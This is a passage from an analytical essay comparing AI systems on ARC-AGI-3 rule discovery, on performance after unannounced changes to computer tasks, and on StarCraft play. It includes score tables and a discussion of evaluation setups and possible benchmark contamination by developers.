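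| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4.75 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 32% even though it finished four of the five levels.

At launch in March 2026, the four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the human, would have scored 6.7%, so the models were making little progress even on the first levels. Two later models did no better, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but scores rose very quickly after that.

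| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The November figures for the adapted setup come from ARC Prize's *Results*. That table does not name the setup, but the standard scores are much lower, so ARC Prize clearly used the adapted one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the standard scores for both models in November 2026, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

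### What the adapted setup adds

The two setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using the developer's general-purpose features. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% in the adapted setup at every reasoning setting, including none, and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup.

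The standard score is arguably the fairer measure, because every model gets the same simple interface, which ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to handle. The foundation also had a reason to distrust elaborate setups. In early tests, a hand-built setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, so the gain came from the setup designers' knowledge of particular games.

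OpenAI replies in *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* that commercial developers normally fit the setup to each model's features. The reply is persuasive on the question of rule discovery, because preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and a person playing them would not forget their reasoning after every move. The lower scores in the standard setup show that models are still poor at deciding what to write down. The setup also changes the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard one but loses to it in the adapted one.

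GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience. In the adapted setup at its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It took notes on objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand that it made up for each game. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards, including one to find routes, one for combat, one to predict the patrols and one to compare its predictions with what happened. The Monopoly agents described earlier used this kind of comparison to detect changes, but their designers had programmed it for them.

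Preparation may explain some of the rise. Developers had 25 public games to study, and could have trained models on many similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with earlier ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. Part of its evidence is that a Gemini model used the correct numbers for ARC's colours without being told them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation uses private games that share few mechanics with the public ones, so training on imitations of the public games should help less. It also bars developers from keeping the test data, though it acknowledges that some could leak over time.

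Not all language models have this ability. In October and November 2026, some new models still scored below 6%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. But smaller specialised systems can do well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% and can run offline.

### Unknown rules and changed rules

A player who starts ARC-AGI-3 doesn't know the rules and has every reason to explore. But when a familiar game changes, a player already has a strategy that used to work and may not look for a new one. Similarly, someone who returns home after their country has changed which side of the road people drive on might step into the street without checking for traffic from the new direction.

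The logic of learning differs too. The learning method in *Memento 3* starts with many possible models of a game and removes those that the record contradicts. In a deterministic game with fixed rules, one failed prediction is enough to reject a model for good:

P(*M* | record) ∝ P(*M*) if *M* predicts everything in the record, and 0 otherwise

where P(*M*) is how likely model *M* seemed at the start. Now suppose a yellow key opens a door, a blue key does not, and after 50 moves the two swap. The old observations contradict "blue opens the door", and the new ones contradict "yellow opens the door". If the agent considers only constant rules, it rejects both. It has to consider the further possibility that yellow worked until a certain time and blue has worked since. It then also has to decide which of its older observations to trust.

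ARC-AGI-3 tests this a little, because later levels can introduce new mechanics and an agent may have to revise its earlier notes. But a new level signals that something may be different. According to *Schema* (2026), which describes agents that write programs to model unknown games, successive levels recombine the game's mechanics. Recombining them mostly adds to what a player knows without making it false.

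*DiG-bench* (2026) tests models in text games with hidden rules. It compares models that are given the rules with models that are not, to separate the ability to discover rules from the ability to use them. The paper also presents five text games, separate from the benchmark, that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games. Their purpose is to test how much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 comes from visual perception and spatial reasoning.

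### When a working strategy fails

For unannounced changes, the best evidence on language models comes from outside games. Singh and colleagues, whose models lost much of their success when a computer task secretly changed, chose the changes with unusual care. They started with a successful solution and looked for an assumption it relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They then made that assumption false while keeping the instructions and the goal the same. Their changes fell into four types:

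- what the agent observes;
- how it can act;
- what it is allowed to do;
- how the computer responds.

They kept a changed task only if the original solution failed, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it in at least one attempt. This avoids the harmless changes that complicated some of the Monopoly tests, but it may also bias the results in GPT-5.5's favor. The table gives success rates on 140 pairs of tasks, with five attempts per task.

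| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

Skill at the original tasks only roughly predicts success after a change. The three weakest models before the change were also the three weakest after it, but GPT-5.4-mini went from five points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to twelve points behind. On two other sets of tasks, the average success rate also fell after a change, from 63.6% to 37.6% on one and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the other.

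Telling the models exactly what had changed, without advice on how to respond, recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. Most of the loss therefore came from having to work out what had changed, rather than from failing to notice that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to identify the cause in 78.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 55.3%. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had just failed.

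More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at its low reasoning setting and 61.9% at its high one, though Kimi-2.6 did best at medium. These tasks pause until the model answers, so the time it spends reasoning doesn't count against its score. Brood War continues while the model reasons, and the delay can make it lose the game.

Singh and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, to adapt to changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on unchanged tasks raised its success on the original test tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on the changed ones only from 7.1% to 11.1%, so the gap between the two grew. Success on changed test tasks reached 29.5% when half of the training tasks contained changes, and 37.9% when the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The test changes were new to the model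 but came from the same generator as the training changes, so the objection to training on many variants also applies here. On a different set of tasks, adding changes to the training raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

The study tested models that predate the sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 games but solved about three-quarters of the changed computer tasks, so a model can evidently repair a plan in familiar surroundings without being good at learning strange visual games. It is unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which is very good at those games, would also lose less performance when a familiar task changes.

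### StarCraft skill without rule discovery, and the reverse

AlphaStar and the leading language models have nearly opposite records.

| System | StarCraft | Unknown rules from the start | Unannounced change to a familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Above 99.8% of rated human players | Not tested | Not tested, beyond at most a minor patch |
| GPT-6 Astra | Beginner level when playing directly; its bots won 7% of games against three top bots | 62.7% (standard) or 99.9% (adapted) on ARC-AGI-3 | Not in Singh and colleagues' study |
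| GPT-5.5 | Not in these StarCraft tests | 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 | 74.5%, down from 97.0% |

Premise 3 is that the ability to handle StarCraft's surprises carries over to games whose rules have changed. GPT-6 Astra shows that a system can be excellent at discovering rules without being good at StarCraft. This weakens the case for using a StarCraft rating to measure progress towards open worlds, since the systems that discover rules best acquired that ability in some other way. It does not refute the premise, because skill at StarCraft may still help a system discover rules, just as knowing Latin may help people learn Italian even though they can learn it without Latin.

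Among the language models, Astra led in both StarCraft tests and also did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, while Grok 4.6 played Brood War badly and scored 2.1% on ARC-AGI-3. This pattern doesn't necessarily support premise 3, because general ability at reasoning and programming could produce it without any skill transferring from StarCraft to other games.

The comparison with AlphaStar is also uneven because AlphaStar trained extensively on StarCraft II, while Astra played the older game without comparable training. Astra may have a reasonable understanding of what an opponent is doing but play too slowly to show it. Unlike StarCraft, ARC-AGI-3 has no clock, so it tests how well a model learns rules when it can think for as long as it likes. ARC Prize describes the benchmark's mechanics and goals as "deterministic" and "closed-ended".

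StarSkirmish could provide a fairer test. It runs on OpenBW, a version of the game whose code is public, so an experimenter could halve one unit's damage before the practice hour begins. Some models would play the ordinary game, some would get the altered game without warning, and some would get it with a note describing the change. If the warned models wrote much better bots than the unwarned ones, the difference would measure how much worse a model's bot is when the model has to discover the change from its own practice games.
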